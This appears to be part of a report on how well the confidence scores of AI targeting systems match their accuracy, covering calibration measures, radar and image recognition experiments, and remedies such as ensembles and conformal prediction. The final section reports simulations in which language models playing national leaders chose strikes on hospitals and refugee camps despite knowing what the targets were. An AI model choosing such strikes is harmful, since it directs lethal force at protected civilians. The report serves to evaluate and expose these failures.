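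Expected calibration error (ECE) summarises the diagram in one number. It is the average gap between confidence and accuracy, weighted by the number of answers in each bin. Suppose that a detector produces 100 boxes:

| Stated confidence | Detections | Correct | Accuracy | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 60 | 48 | 0.80 | 0.15 |
| 0.70 | 40 | 26 | 0.65 | 0.05 |

ECE = 0.6 × 0.15 + 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.11

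On average, stated confidence differs from accuracy by 11 percentage points. Expected calibration error (ECE) ignores the direction of each gap, so it doesn't distinguish overconfidence from underconfidence. Here both gaps reflect overconfidence.

The Brier score, which comes from weather forecasting, does not require sorting answers into bins. For each answer, testers take the difference between the stated confidence and the outcome (1 if right, 0 if wrong) and square it. The score is the average of these squares, and lower is better. A wrong answer at 0.95 confidence adds 0.9025 to the total, while a right one adds 0.0025. The 100 detections above have a Brier score of 0.202. If the detector had stated its true accuracies, 0.80 and 0.65, the score would have been 0.187. If it had stated its overall accuracy, 0.74, every time, the score would have been 0.192. The detector's confidence scores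 therefore did worse than a constant, even though the boxes with higher scores were right more often.

Giving every box a constant confidence of 0.74 would produce an ECE of zero, but it wouldn't help anyone decide which boxes to trust. The Brier score penalises uninformative confidence, but it depends on both calibration and accuracy, so a poor score could result from either.

ECE has other weaknesses, several of which Lane lists. It depends on where the bins begin and end, and it tends to be higher in small tests, where chance alone produces gaps. Errors in opposite directions can also cancel out within a bin. Suppose 40 detections have a confidence of 0.80 and 32 are correct, including all 20 in open desert but only 12 of the 20 in woodland. The gap is zero, but the woodland detections have an accuracy of 0.60 and are badly overconfident. Lane describes a version of the reliability diagram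 that splits each bin into groups to show such differences.

### Confident errors behind a low average

A low expected calibration error (ECE) can hide the errors that a confidence threshold fails to catch. Suppose a detector produces 980 boxes at a confidence of 0.60, of which 588 are correct, and 20 boxes at 0.99, of which 10 are correct. The large group is perfectly calibrated. The small group has a gap of 0.49 between confidence and accuracy but makes up only 2 percent of the boxes, so the ECE is about 0.01. A buyer who saw only that figure would think the detector excellent, but a unit that acted only on boxes above 0.9 would be wrong half the time.

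Maximum calibration error is the largest gap in any bin, here 0.49. Lane suggests it may be the most suitable measure for safety-critical uses, but it is unstable in small tests because a bin with few answers can have a large gap by chance. Wenger, Kjellström and Triebel (2020), in *Non-Parametric Calibration for Classification*, measure confident errors more directly by averaging the stated confidence of all the wrong answers. In the earlier example of 100 detections, this average is 0.82. Even a calibrated model makes some errors at high confidence, so the figure is most useful for comparing models of similar accuracy.

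Martin-Maroto, Abderrahaman-Elena and de Polavieja (2026), in *Beyond ECE*, prove that a set of answers can have an ECE close to zero and still carry an unlimited risk of overconfidence. They propose the calibrated size ratio, which gives each wrong answer a weight of 1/(1 − c), where c is its stated confidence, then divides the sum of the weights by the total number of answers. An error at 0.60 has a weight of 2.5, and an error at 0.99 has a weight of 100. For a calibrated model, the result should be close to 1. For the detector with 1,000 boxes, it is:

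(392 × 2.5 + 10 × 100) / 1,000 = 1.98

A calibrated detector would need to produce about twice as many boxes before errors like these became likely. The 10 errors at 0.99 confidence account for slightly more of those boxes than the 392 errors at 0.60.

Martin-Maroto and colleagues applied the ratio to 15 public datasets, using a model built from decision trees. They also tested two common corrections for confidence scores. Isotonic regression, which replaces each score with the accuracy seen at similar scores, raised the number of datasets with strong evidence of overconfidence from 2 to 10. It assigns a confidence of exactly 1 to all later answers in the top group if every answer in that group was right in the data used to fit the correction. Platt scaling, which fits a smooth curve instead, produced no such cases.

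The calibrated size ratio is sensitive by design, which is also its main weakness. One wrong answer at 0.9999 confidence counts for 10,000, so a single mislabelled test picture can change the verdict on a model. For a targeting model, the simplest check is the share of answers above the threshold in use that are wrong, reported with the number of answers it is based on.

### Objects that never receive a score

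Calibration is harder to define for a detector than for a model that labels whole pictures, because a missed object has no box and so no stated confidence. *A Theoretical and Practical Framework for Evaluating Uncertainty Calibration in Object Detection* (Conde, Lopes and Premebida, 2023) points out that the usual measure, detection expected calibration error (ECE), replaces accuracy with precision and ignores misses. Suppose that a detector searches an area with 100 launchers and draws ten boxes, each with a confidence of 0.9, and nine are correct. Its detection ECE is zero, although it has missed 91 launchers.

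Lane describes alternatives from Conde and colleagues that count missed objects. One resembles the Brier score. For a box with confidence c, it adds (1 − c)² if the box is correct and c² if it is false, and it adds 1 for each missed object. The ten boxes add only 0.9 to the total, while the 91 missed launchers add 91. The total reflects the failure but mixes calibration with sensitivity. Testers can keep the two separate by reporting detection ECE and sensitivity side by side.

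The choice of threshold also affects how detectors rank. Kuzucu and colleagues compared several detectors on everyday photographs, and the one with the worst detection ECE at the customary threshold of 0.30 had the best at 0.70. A test can therefore favour the wrong detector if its threshold differs from the one in use.

Calibration can also vary within a single image. *Multivariate Confidence Calibration for Object Detection* (Küppers et al., 2020) introduced detection ECE partly so that testers could break it down by the position and size of each box. According to Lane, the breakdown showed that calibration was generally worse near the edges of an image than in the middle. Sorting boxes by confidence, horizontal position, vertical position, width and height, with only five steps for each, takes 3,125 bins, so most bins will be nearly empty unless the test is very large.

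Researchers also disagree about what a detector's confidence should mean. Kuzucu and colleagues want it to match how well the box fits the object, so that boxes with a confidence of 0.5 overlap their objects by 0.5 on average. This gives later software more detail about the box, but it suits targeting poorly because a score of 0.5 could mean either a loose box around an object that is certainly a launcher or a tight box with an even chance of containing a truck.

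### How many trials a claim needs

A detector that makes no errors in a test can still make errors later. If its true error rate were 1 percent, it would have about a 5 percent chance of making no errors in 300 independent trials (0.99^300 ≈ 0.05). An error-free test of that size therefore rules out only error rates above about 1 percent, at the conventional 95 percent level of statistical confidence (which is different from the model's stated confidence). For n trials without an error, the upper limit is roughly 3/n, so showing that errors occur in fewer than one case in 10,000 would take about 30,000 error-free trials.

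When testers check whether a model's high stated confidence is accurate, only its high-confidence answers count as trials. Twenty correct answers in a row at a stated confidence of 0.99 are compatible with an error rate of up to 14 percent. It takes about 300 correct answers in a row to show that the accuracy is at least 0.99.

The trials also have to be independent. A drone may film the same truck for hundreds of frames, and a model that mislabels it in one frame will probably mislabel it in the next. The plan in *Zephyron* is therefore to count encounters with an object as well as individual frames. If every frame of a truck gets the same label, 300 frames of ten trucks amount to only ten trials, and ten trials without an error are compatible with an error rate of up to 26 percent. The 24 radar images in the test by Palm and colleagues all covered the same 6 square kilometres of forest,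 so the test's false-alarm rate may not hold for other terrain.

Rare classes have the fewest test examples, so errors on them barely change overall accuracy. If a test contains 5,000 trucks and 12 launchers of a rare type, a model can get all 12 launchers wrong and lose only a quarter of a percentage point. *Query2Uncertainty* (2026) computes calibration error separately for each class and averages the results, so that rare classes count equally. The average then includes very uncertain estimates, because the rare classes still have few examples. A model that recognises 11 of the 12 launchers has a measured sensitivity of 92 percent, with a 95 percent interval from about 65 to 98 percent.

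### When the labels are wrong

All these measures assume that the testers know the right answers. Penquitt, Klees and colleagues (2026), in *Object Detection Benchmarks are Incomplete*, checked this assumption for four standard collections of street scenes and everyday photographs. They had people search the images again for objects that the labels had missed, and at least 11 people judged the class of each one. Experts then reviewed 500 or 600 images from each collection. They found that the original labels omitted 11 percent of visible objects in the best collection and 42 percent in the worst, a set of street scenes called KITTI, whose makers had deliberately left some regions unlabelled. The new labels still missed between 4 and 12 percent.

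Missing labels can make correct detections look like confident errors. If a detector marks a real but unlabelled car with 0.95 confidence, the test records a false positive at that confidence. Penquitt and colleagues ranked one detector's apparent false positives by confidence and compared the highest-scoring ones with new labels. Depending on the dataset, 28 to 57 percent of these revealed a mistake in the original labels, such as a missing object or a badly placed box. A tester who finds a confident error should check the label before counting it against the model.

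New labels can also change which detector scores higher. On KITTI, the average precision of a detector fine-tuned on the original labels fell from 78.5 to 27.3 percent, while a general-purpose detector's rose from 29.2 to 39.4 percent, partly because some of its apparent false positives were real objects. Rankings on the other collections changed little.

When people disagree about what an image shows, Penquitt and colleagues record the disagreement as a soft label. If 8 of 11 people see a launcher and 3 see a truck, the label is 0.73 launcher. If a detector reports 0.95 launcher for that image, its confidence is higher than the share of people who saw a launcher. Agreement doesn't guarantee that a label is correct, however, because a good decoy might fool all 11 people.

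People who see a suggested label are more likely to choose it. For kitchen objects in one collection, a suggestion raised the share of people choosing the suggested class by about 17 percentage points, though suggestions had no such effect for KITTI. If the US airborne corps' analysts tend to accept a detector's labels, and testers treat the analysts' decisions as ground truth, the detector will appear more accurate and better calibrated than it is.

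The truth can be even harder to establish for scoring models. Analysts can sometimes visit or re-photograph a suspected launcher, but whether a man on a list was a fighter may still be disputed after his death. A test that takes its answers from intelligence files measures only how well the model agrees with those files.

### Testing in one place and using the model in another

A measured calibration error applies only to data like the test data. Kuzucu and colleagues took a detector of everyday objects with a detection ECE of 12.8 percentage points and corrected its scores by isotonic regression. The correction lowered the error to 1.3 points when they fitted it on photographs from the same collection as the test, but raised it to 14.2 points when they fitted it on a different collection of everyday photographs. Images from a training range and a war zone may differ more than these two collections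 do.

Calibration can fail even if vehicles and terrain look identical in the test area and the area of use, because the base rate may differ. Suppose that one in ten objects in the test area is a launcher, and that the model with 90 percent sensitivity and a 1 percent false-positive rate gives every flag a confidence of 0.91. That confidence is calibrated, as the base-rate table shows. In an area where only one object in a hundred is a launcher, the model still gives each flag a confidence of 0.91, but only 48 percent of its flags are correct.

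This overconfidence is simple to correct if the model's sensitivity and false-positive rate stay the same. A confidence of 0.91 corresponds to odds of about 10 to 1. The odds that an object is a launcher were 1 to 9 in the test area and are 1 to 99 in the new one, which is 11 times lower. Dividing 10 to 1 by 11 gives odds of 10 to 11, or a probability of 48 percent. To apply the correction, the user has to know how common launchers are in the new area, which is often what the search was meant to find out.

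## Laboratory experiments on image recognition and its confidence scores

Most laboratory evidence on the confidence of image models comes from public collections of everyday photographs. The best known, ImageNet, has about 1.3 million training photographs in 1,000 classes. Researchers train a network on such a collection and compare its confidence scores with its accuracy on new photographs, some of which they distort or take from another source. These experiments let researchers change one thing at a time, which is rarely possible with a system in use, though they don't involve weapons.

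### Overconfident and underconfident networks

The common belief that neural networks are overconfident comes largely from *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017). The paper tested a five-layer network of a 1990s design and a 110-layer one on small photographs in 100 classes. The newer network was more accurate, but its expected calibration error (ECE), the average gap between confidence and accuracy, was 16.5 percentage points, compared with 4.9 for the older one. On ImageNet, two large networks had ECEs of 5.5 and 6.3 points.

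Calibration worsened as the researchers made networks deeper and wider. It improved when they penalised large weights more heavily, and kept improving past the penalty that gave the best accuracy. In one training run, the share of test photographs that the network mislabelled fell from 29 to 27 percent, but its confidence scores got worse, which raised the cross-entropy loss on those photographs.

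Two years later, in *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019) applied 16 kinds of distortion, such as blur, at five strengths to ImageNet photographs, producing 80 altered test sets. An ordinary network's ECE was above 10.2 points on half of these sets and above 16.4 on a quarter of them. Good calibration on the original photographs usually did not carry over to the altered ones.

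In *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, Minderer, Djolonga and colleagues (2021) tested 180 models from 16 families. The most recent designs, including vision transformers, were more accurate and better calibrated than the networks of 2017, and their calibration worsened more slowly as the images became more distorted.

*Beyond Overconfidence* (Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner, 2025) found that three recent networks were underconfident on ordinary ImageNet photographs. One of the three, ConvNeXt, was right 86.2 percent of the time but had an expected calibration error (ECE) of 9.4 points, mostly because its confidence was too low. An older vision transformer was less accurate, at 81.8 percent, but had an ECE of 3.8 points.

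Underconfidence partly protected the newer networks' calibration against distribution shift. Distortion lowers accuracy more than it lowers confidence, so as distortion increases, an underconfident network first becomes better calibrated and only later overconfident. On a freshly collected version of the ImageNet test set, the ECE of the three newer networks fell by 2.2 to 3.7 points, while the older networks' ECE rose by 1.6 to 5.1 points.

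This protection probably does not extend to military images. Hekler and colleagues also adapted four of the network designs to medical image collections (ultrasound, X-ray, skin and retina) that ranged from 780 to about 109,000 images. When they distorted the skin images, calibration error rose with classification error in every network, including the newer ones. They concluded that the networks' robustness on ImageNet came from earlier training on vast numbers of similar photographs, although they did not test that cause separately. Radar and infrared images of vehicles are more like the medical collections than ImageNet, because they are specialised and some classes have few examples.

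Earlier training on general photographs still helps calibration. In *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?*, Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2025) trained 420 models on eight tasks and tested them on images from other scanners, populations and places. Networks adapted from large pretrained models were substantially better calibrated on the new images than networks trained from scratch. A developer of a targeting model should therefore start from a pretrained network, but can't assume that its calibration on photographs will carry over to radar images.

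### Radar recognition

Radar can image vehicles at night and through cloud, so armed forces have long wanted software that recognises targets in radar images. Researchers usually test such software on the MSTAR dataset, which two US defence research organisations released in the late 1990s. In the usual test, the network receives a small image of a single vehicle and chooses among ten types. *Adaptive Residual Transformation for Enhanced Feature-Based OOD Detection in SAR Imagery* (Lee and Kim, 2024) notes that the best networks achieve near-perfect scores on MSTAR.

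Part of the high score comes from the background, which radar engineers call clutter. *Learning Invariant Representation via Contrastive Feature Alignment* (2023) reports that the people who collected MSTAR often took all their images of one vehicle type against the same ground. *Discovering and Explaining the Non-Causality of Deep Learning in SAR ATR* (2023) argues that networks use the ground's brightness and texture as cues to the vehicle type.

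*How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?* (2026) collects experiments that measured how much networks rely on the ground around a vehicle to identify it. One team trained a network on patches of ground with no vehicle in them, and it still identified the correct vehicle type more than 40 percent of the time, compared with 10 percent for guessing among the ten types. Another team took a trained network that scored 98 percent and removed the ground from the test images, and its score fell to 33 percent. When the team instead hid the vehicle and left the ground, the score fell to 27 percent, so the network depended on the ground almost as much as on the vehicle.

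Images without any ground are unfamiliar to the networks, so that experiment may exaggerate how much they depend on it. A fairer test replaced the ground with ground from other images, and accuracy fell to between 50 and 60 percent. Most of these experiments used small networks and a single training run. They also measured only accuracy, so they do not show how confident the networks were when they were wrong.

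Lee and Kim did look at confidence, using vehicle types left out of the network's training. They trained the network on five of the ten MSTAR types (a self-propelled gun and four troop carriers and scout vehicles), then tested it on all ten. The five unknown types were two tanks, an anti-aircraft gun, a truck and a bulldozer. Confidence was lower for most of the unknown vehicles than for the known ones, so a threshold separated the two groups fairly well.

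The researchers then swapped the groups, training on the tanks, anti-aircraft gun, truck and bulldozer and treating the other five types as unknown. Many unknown vehicles now received confidence scores as high as those of the known ones, and no threshold separated the two groups well. The best threshold had hardly changed, so a user could not have told from its value that it had stopped working. A threshold that filters out one set of unfamiliar vehicles may therefore fail on another. In both experiments, the researchers found the best threshold by using the test answers, which a military user would not have.

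When a network is trained on simulated images, its accuracy on real ones can also depend on the random weights from which training starts. Rainey and colleagues trained 50 copies of their radar network on the same noisy simulations, changing only those starting weights. The copies' accuracy ranged from 70 to 87 percent on real images from familiar viewing angles, and from 11 to 96 percent on 114 real images from a steeper angle, which showed two of the vehicle types.

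Chance in training determined whether a network could handle the new angle, and ordinary test scores gave little indication of which networks could. A developer who trains one network and tests it only at familiar angles could deploy the best or the worst of these copies without knowing which. This variation is also a reason for caution about radar studies that report a single training run.

### Vision-language models

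A common test for object hallucination in vision-language models consists of yes-or-no questions, such as whether an image shows an aircraft. Only half the questions are about objects in the image, so a model that always answers yes scores 50 percent. The hardest questions are about absent objects that often appear alongside those in the image, because the language prior makes the model more likely to answer yes. Another type of test counts the objects a model invents when it describes an image freely.

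Targets are rare here too, so even a low error rate can produce many false alarms. If a model wrongly answers yes to 5 percent of questions about absent objects, and an analyst has it check 2,000 empty tiles of a satellite image for launchers, it will report launchers in about 100 of them.

The most recent evidence on simple visual errors comes from *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026), a Google study of everyday tasks that ran 18 models six times on each of 544 questions. The questions are easy for people, and 316 of them include an image. They come in groups of four close variants. In one group, a question about how many mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them is followed by similar questions about other scenes.

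The five best models answered between 96 and 98 percent of questions correctly on a single try. The researchers counted a group as solved only if a model answered each of its four variants correctly on all four tries, for 16 correct answers in total. The five models solved 86 percent of groups on average by that standard. If their errors had been spread at random, they would have solved about 60 percent (0.97^16), so the errors must cluster on particular questions.

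About 73 percent of wrong answers were errors of visual perception. Models misjudged a position, direction or path in 31 percent of wrong answers and miscounted objects in 23 percent. Partly hidden or overlapping objects were a recurring cause. An AI judge classified the errors, and a second AI judge agreed on the cause in 84 percent of cases.

Longer reasoning helped little with images. With more reasoning, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon solved 98 percent of the mathematical and rule-following groups, up from 55 percent, but only 70 percent of the vision groups, up from 67 percent. If a model has misread the picture, further reasoning mostly starts from the same misreading.

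Asking the same model again is also a limited check. On average, about half the shortfall in group scores came from questions that a model got wrong on all six tries. Asking a different model may not help either, because the models tended to fail on the same questions. In one spatial reasoning group, 15 of the 18 models failed the same variant but mostly got the other three right.

The AI judge recorded whether each wrong answer expressed doubt or offered alternatives, but the researchers did not ask the models for numerical confidence. Anthropic's models expressed doubt or offered alternatives on 39 percent of the questions they failed, Google's on 14 percent and OpenAI's on 7 percent. Most wrong answers therefore gave the reader no warning. The figures can't show whether doubt is a useful sign of error, because nobody recorded how often the models expressed it when they were right.

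Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least one earlier model had failed, so the error rates they report don't apply to ordinary use. The images also aren't satellite or drone pictures. The comparison with people is more informative, because it suggests that an analyst who looks at the image can catch errors that another AI model would miss. Individual people answered 91 percent of the main questions correctly, a lower share than the best models did, but they made different errors. In a larger set of candidate questions, people did best on vision and worst on mathematics and rule-following, while the order was reversed for the models.

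Models score much lower on harder visual tests. *An Exam for Active Observers* (2026) set tasks that require a viewer to go over an image repeatedly, such as counting the separate regions in a drawing. The best model tested in July 2026, GPT-5.5, solved 9 of 85 tasks, while three people averaged 96 percent. *HumanSightBench* (2026) also found consistent weaknesses, using 2,876 questions that people find easy. Searching a large overhead image for small objects is arguably more like these tasks than like counting mugs, but only a test on overhead images could show how well the newest models do it.

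### Inputs chosen to mislead

Decoys and deliberately altered inputs can cause confident errors. Tests with blur or noise don't measure this risk, because those distortions aren't aimed at a particular model's weaknesses. An opponent looks for inputs that the model gets wrong, so good calibration on average gives little protection.

Even unaltered photographs can mislead a model if somebody selects them for that purpose. The test set ImageNet-A contains 7,500 natural photographs that a widely used network had mislabelled. Hekler and colleagues found that older networks became far more overconfident on these photographs than on ordinary ones, while newer networks were much less affected. However, the photographs were selected because they fooled an older design, and an opponent with access to a newer model could select photographs that fool that one.

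### Temperature scaling

Temperature scaling corrects a model's confidence after training. Developers set aside some labelled images from training and use them to choose a single number, T. They pick the T that gives the lowest cross-entropy loss on those images when the network's raw scores are divided by it. The software then divides every new set of raw scores by T before converting them to confidence.

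Temperature scaling with T = 2 shrinks a gap of 6 between two labels' scores to 3, which lowers the confidence from 0.998 to 0.953. The label with the highest score stays the same, so temperature scaling never corrects a wrong label. With two classes, it also keeps the answers in the same order of confidence. An error that ranked above most correct answers still does, and a user who adjusts the confidence threshold to match the scaling will see the same list of answers.

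The method works well on familiar images. Guo and colleagues used it to reduce the ECE of their 110-layer network from 16.5 to 1.3 points, and that of a large ImageNet network from 5.5 to 1.9. A more flexible correction with thousands of adjustable numbers raised the 110-layer network's ECE to 25.5 points, because it fitted chance patterns in the small set of images used to tune it.

Temperature scaling loses much of its benefit under distribution shift. When Ovadia and colleagues tested it on distorted ImageNet photographs, it reduced the median expected calibration error (ECE) only from 10.2 to 7.2 points. In their test on online ad click data with some of the input categories scrambled, it raised the median ECE from 9.7 to 11.3 points.

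Temperature scaling can also remove the protection that underconfidence gives. Correcting an underconfident network requires a T below 1, which raises every confidence score. If the images then become harder, the raised scores are too high. Hekler and colleagues observed this with a network called EVA. Under the two strongest levels of distortion, its ECE was 1.8 and 3.4 points higher with temperature scaling than without it.

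Roschewitz and colleagues made the method more robust by adding photographs of textures, unrelated to the task, to the images they used for fitting. They added about one texture for every ten ordinary images. For single networks, this improved calibration on shifted images in all eight tasks but often worsened it on familiar ones. A developer has to decide which kind of image matters more before knowing how many of each the model will process.

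### Ensembles

An ensemble is a group of networks that developers train separately, usually on the same data but from different random starting weights. The software gives each image to every network and averages their confidence in each label. The networks mostly agree on familiar images but often disagree on unfamiliar ones, and the disagreement lowers the average. If three networks give "launcher" confidences of 0.98, 0.95 and 0.20, the ensemble's confidence is 0.71.

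Ovadia and colleagues compared ensembles of ten networks with other methods on distorted photographs from two collections, ImageNet and the smaller CIFAR-10. One of the other methods, dropout, runs a single network many times with different units switched off at random and averages the results. The table shows ECE in percentage points. A quarter of the distorted test sets had an ECE above the upper-quartile figure.

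| Method | ImageNet, median | ImageNet, upper quartile | CIFAR-10, median | CIFAR-10, upper quartile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 10.2 | 16.4 | 12.7 | 28.8 |
| Temperature scaling | 7.2 | 12.9 | 4.9 | 18.0 |
| Dropout | 4.3 | 10.9 | 3.4 | 17.4 |
| Ensemble of ten | 3.2 | 5.3 | 3.7 | 11.0 |

The ensembles' advantage was greatest where distortion was severe. Five networks gave most of the benefit of ten. Doubling the width of a single network gave no such benefit, so the gain came from combining separate networks rather than from having more computing units. However, five networks need about five times the computation and memory of one, which may be too much for a small drone.

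Roschewitz and colleagues confirmed the advantage of ensembles, using three networks in each, on real changes of scanner, place and population. They got the best results by adapting pretrained networks, applying temperature scaling to each one and then averaging their predictions. Adding textures to the images used to fit the scaling had helped single networks but often made ensembles worse.

Ensembles have the best record of the remedies that researchers have compared under distribution shift, but they help only when their members disagree. The 50 radar networks of Rainey and colleagues would probably have disagreed about many images from the steeper angle, since some labelled nearly all of them correctly and others nearly none. But if every network in an ensemble has learned to associate launchers with sand from the same training images, they will all label a truck on sand as a launcher,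 and the averaged prediction will be as confident as the individual ones.

### Detecting unfamiliar inputs

Rainey and colleagues tested an alarm on radar networks. The alarm goes off when the network's internal description of an image is far from those of all its training images. The researchers set the distance limit so that the alarm would flag about 1 percent of images like those in training.

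It flagged far more of the other images, including many that the networks classified correctly. It might still help if the networks classified the images it did not flag much more reliably. The table shows the results for 1,345 real radar images and the four networks that the researchers examined closely.

| Network | Correct, all images | Share flagged | Correct, unflagged images | Correct, flagged images |
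|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 69% | 30% | 76% | 52% |
| B | 80% | 30% | 85% | 69% |
| C | 81% | 16% | 83% | 72% |
| D | 87% | 32% | 92% | 78% |

Flagged images were more likely to have wrong labels. Withholding the labels of flagged images would have raised accuracy by 2 to 7 percentage points, but more than half of the withheld labels were correct. On images from the steeper angle, the alarm flagged 82 to 96 percent for each of the four networks. One network labeled 81 percent of these images correctly and another only 26 percent, so the alarm couldn't show which network still worked.

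Lee and Kim designed a method for detecting unknown types of vehicles. It subtracts the network's internal description of a new vehicle from the descriptions of training vehicles, one known type at a time. The differences should be small for two vehicles of the same type, so if no known type matches closely, the method labels the vehicle unknown. With 1,784 training images, it detected 87 percent of unknown vehicles and correctly accepted 88 percent of known ones.

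With a quarter of those training images, it caught 82 percent of the unknown vehicles and accepted 74 percent of the known ones. When the known and unknown types were then swapped, it caught only 52 percent of the unknown vehicles. With just 90 training images of the original types, it caught 8 percent and accepted almost everything else as known. Such an alarm is therefore least reliable for a force that has few images of the vehicles it wants to recognise. It may also miss a decoy or a crane truck if the model's internal description of that object is close to its description of a launcher.

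### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction replaces a single label with a set of possible labels and guarantees how often the set will contain the correct one. Suppose a developer wants the set to include the correct label at least 90 percent of the time and has 99 labelled images that were not used in training. The developer records the network's confidence in each image's correct label, then sorts the 99 values from highest to lowest. If the 90th value is 0.30, the software then lists every label with a confidence of at least 0.30 for each new image. A blurred vehicle that scores 0.55 for "launcher" and 0.40 for "truck" gets both labels.

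The guarantee follows from a simple argument about rank. If the new image comes from the same source as the other 99, the confidence in its correct label is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined order. The chance that it falls in the top 90 places, and so that the set contains the correct label, is at least 90 percent. In general, for a permitted error rate α:

probability that the set contains the correct label ≥ 1 − α

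The argument holds even if the network is badly overconfident, because it uses only the order of the values. It does require exchangeability, which means that reordering the 100 images would not change how likely they are to occur together. Images drawn at random from one collection meet this condition, but images from a new area usually don't, and neither do successive frames of a drone video.

Under distribution shift, the guarantee no longer holds. If the correct label scores at least 0.30 in only 70 percent of images from a new area, only 70 percent of the sets will contain it, and the output will not show the change. Developers can restore the guarantee by giving more weight to the labelled images that resemble those in the new area, but they have to know how much more common each kind of image is there. If a type of vehicle is missing from the list of classes, no set can contain its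 correct label. For example, a crane that scores 0.97 as a launcher gets the one-label set "launcher", which looks certain.

Even without any shift, the guarantee holds only on average across all images. Suppose that 1,000 images show 950 trucks and 50 launchers. If the sets contain the correct label for 890 of the trucks but only 10 of the launchers, they still satisfy the 90 percent guarantee. Developers can prevent this imbalance by setting a separate cut-off for each class, but they need enough labelled images of each. A useful 99 percent guarantee for launchers requires at least 99 labelled launchers, because with fewer the method must include "launcher" in every set.

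### Abstention

Software can use any of these methods to determine when to abstain, which means withholding an answer and passing the image to a person. In the simplest version, the software abstains when its confidence score is below a threshold. Developers choose the threshold using labelled images, so that the remaining answers are accurate enough. With conformal prediction, the software can instead abstain whenever the prediction set contains more than one label.

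Abstention depends on wrong answers having lower confidence than right ones, which is often not the case for unfamiliar inputs. Ovadia and colleagues trained models to assign DNA sequences to ten kinds of bacteria, then tested them on a mix that included sequences from 60 other kinds. Even the best method, an ensemble, was right on less than 65 percent of the answers it gave with a confidence of at least 0.9. The experiment used DNA rather than images, but the same problem arises when a detector is shown vehicles outside its list of classes.

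Distribution shift can also change how much work abstention creates for analysts. When fog rolls in, the model's confidence should fall, and a threshold that used to send 5 percent of images to analysts might then send 40 percent. It is more dangerous if confidence stays high, because the workload doesn't change and the analysts have no sign that anything is wrong.

A buyer may have to choose between an accurate model and a better-calibrated one. Minderer and colleagues compared two such models in a simulation that gave a fixed penalty for each withheld answer and a larger one for each wrong answer. One model's error rate was 8 percentage points lower, while the other's expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.9 points lower. The more accurate model had a lower total penalty as long as it withheld no more than about 70 percent of its answers. The comparison supports choosing accuracy when the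 difference in calibration is small. It doesn't cover a model whose confidence is wrong by tens of points, like the Air Force program in the 2021 test.

### From the laboratory to combat

A laboratory experiment can show that a kind of error occurs and what causes it, but not how often it will occur in a war. The frequency depends on the vehicles, backgrounds and weather in the images, which the experimenter chooses in the laboratory. Lee and Kim got good or poor results from the same ten vehicles depending on which five they left out of training. In combat, the opponent can influence these conditions and use vehicles or decoys that nobody tested.

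The MSTAR tests start with an image of a vehicle, so they don't measure how many false alarms a detector would raise while searching a province. ImageNet experiments use software to distort images, and Roschewitz and colleagues warn that results with artificial distortions may not hold for real changes. Smoke, camouflage and battle damage may affect a model differently from blur.

Some of these differences may make the laboratory results too pessimistic. Armed forces may have far more images of the relevant vehicles than public datasets contain, and a targeting team can compare a detection with drone video or intercepted signals before acting on it. The experiments test one image at a time, so they can't measure how many errors such checks would catch, or how many errors analysts would accept because the confidence score was high.

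The remedies also require labelled images from the place where the model is in use, which are plentiful in a laboratory but scarce in a war. Developers need them to refit a temperature, renew a conformal guarantee or find out that either has failed. After a strike, the object in the image may no longer exist, and nobody may be able to reach the site to find out what it was.

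## Laboratory experiments on language models that advise on targets

Advice on what to attack, unlike a detector's label for a photograph, often has no agreed right answer. Researchers who test language models as military advisers have therefore mostly counted how often a model chooses a target that the law protects, or scored its plans against a checklist written by experts. The best evidence on whether a language model's stated confidence matches its accuracy comes from tests on civilian material, such as logic puzzles and office documents.

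### The "Red Lines" simulations

In *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War*, Drinkall (2025) had three language models, GPT-4o, Gemini-2.5 and LLaMA-3.1, play the leaders of countries at war. In each simulation, one model played all six countries. Each simulation began with a surprise missile and air attack by an invented country, Oceana, on its neighbour Eastland, and ran for 14 turns. On each turn, every country could send messages and choose up to three other actions from a list of 30. Drinkall ran 30 simulations with each model, ten each in the South China Sea, Eastern Europe and the Middle East.

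Half of the listed actions were strikes. Five were on military targets such as airbases, five on civilian targets such as hospitals and refugee camps, and five on dual-use targets such as power stations and railway stations, which serve both civilians and armed forces. International humanitarian law, which governs conduct in war, forbids attacks directed at civilian objects. An attack on a dual-use target may be lawful, depending on the military advantage and the expected harm to civilians.

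The civilian target rate is the average number of civilian strikes per simulation. If C₁ is the number in the first simulation, C₂ the number in the second and so on, then:

civilian target rate = (C₁ + C₂ + … + C₃₀) / 30

Drinkall computed the dual-use target rate in the same way.

| Model | Civilian target rate | Simulations with a civilian strike | Dual-use target rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3.1 | 3.47 | 67% | 17.43 |
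| GPT-4o | 1.50 | about 33% | 16.83 |
| Gemini-2.5 | 0.90 | 17% | 14.77 |

The rates are counts per simulation, not shares of all actions. Six countries taking three actions each on 14 turns can take 252 actions, so 3.47 civilian strikes are about 1.4 percent of the possible total. Despite the low rate per action, two-thirds of LLaMA-3.1's simulations included at least one civilian strike.

The civilian strikes were also clustered. Gemini-2.5's rate of 0.90 amounts to 27 strikes, all in 5 of its 30 simulations, while LLaMA-3.1 made 104 in 20 of its 30. Both models averaged about five civilian strikes in the simulations that had any, so they differed mainly in how many simulations had them. With only 30 simulations per model, the difference between these two models' civilian target rates was the only one that was statistically clear. Dual-use rates did not clearly differ between models, nor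 did civilian strikes between regions.

As the war went on, the share of turns in which at least one country struck a civilian target rose from 2.5 percent in the first four turns to 25 percent in the last five. Drinkall also gave each type of civilian and dual-use target an expected number of civilian deaths, averaged from three of the deadliest recent attacks on such places. The average expected deaths for the chosen targets rose from 16.5 in the early turns to 27.7 in the late ones. These figures are rough. The value for a hospital, 210, is the average of attacks that killed 60, 100 and 471 people, and one of the paper's two lists of civilian targets gives 64 for a refugee camp while the other gives 86.

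The models chose these unlawful strikes even though they had correct information about the targets. The list named each target plainly, and its entry for the hospital strike stated that the attack would end emergency care in the area. Neither a better detector nor a calibrated confidence score for the target's identity would prevent this kind of failure.

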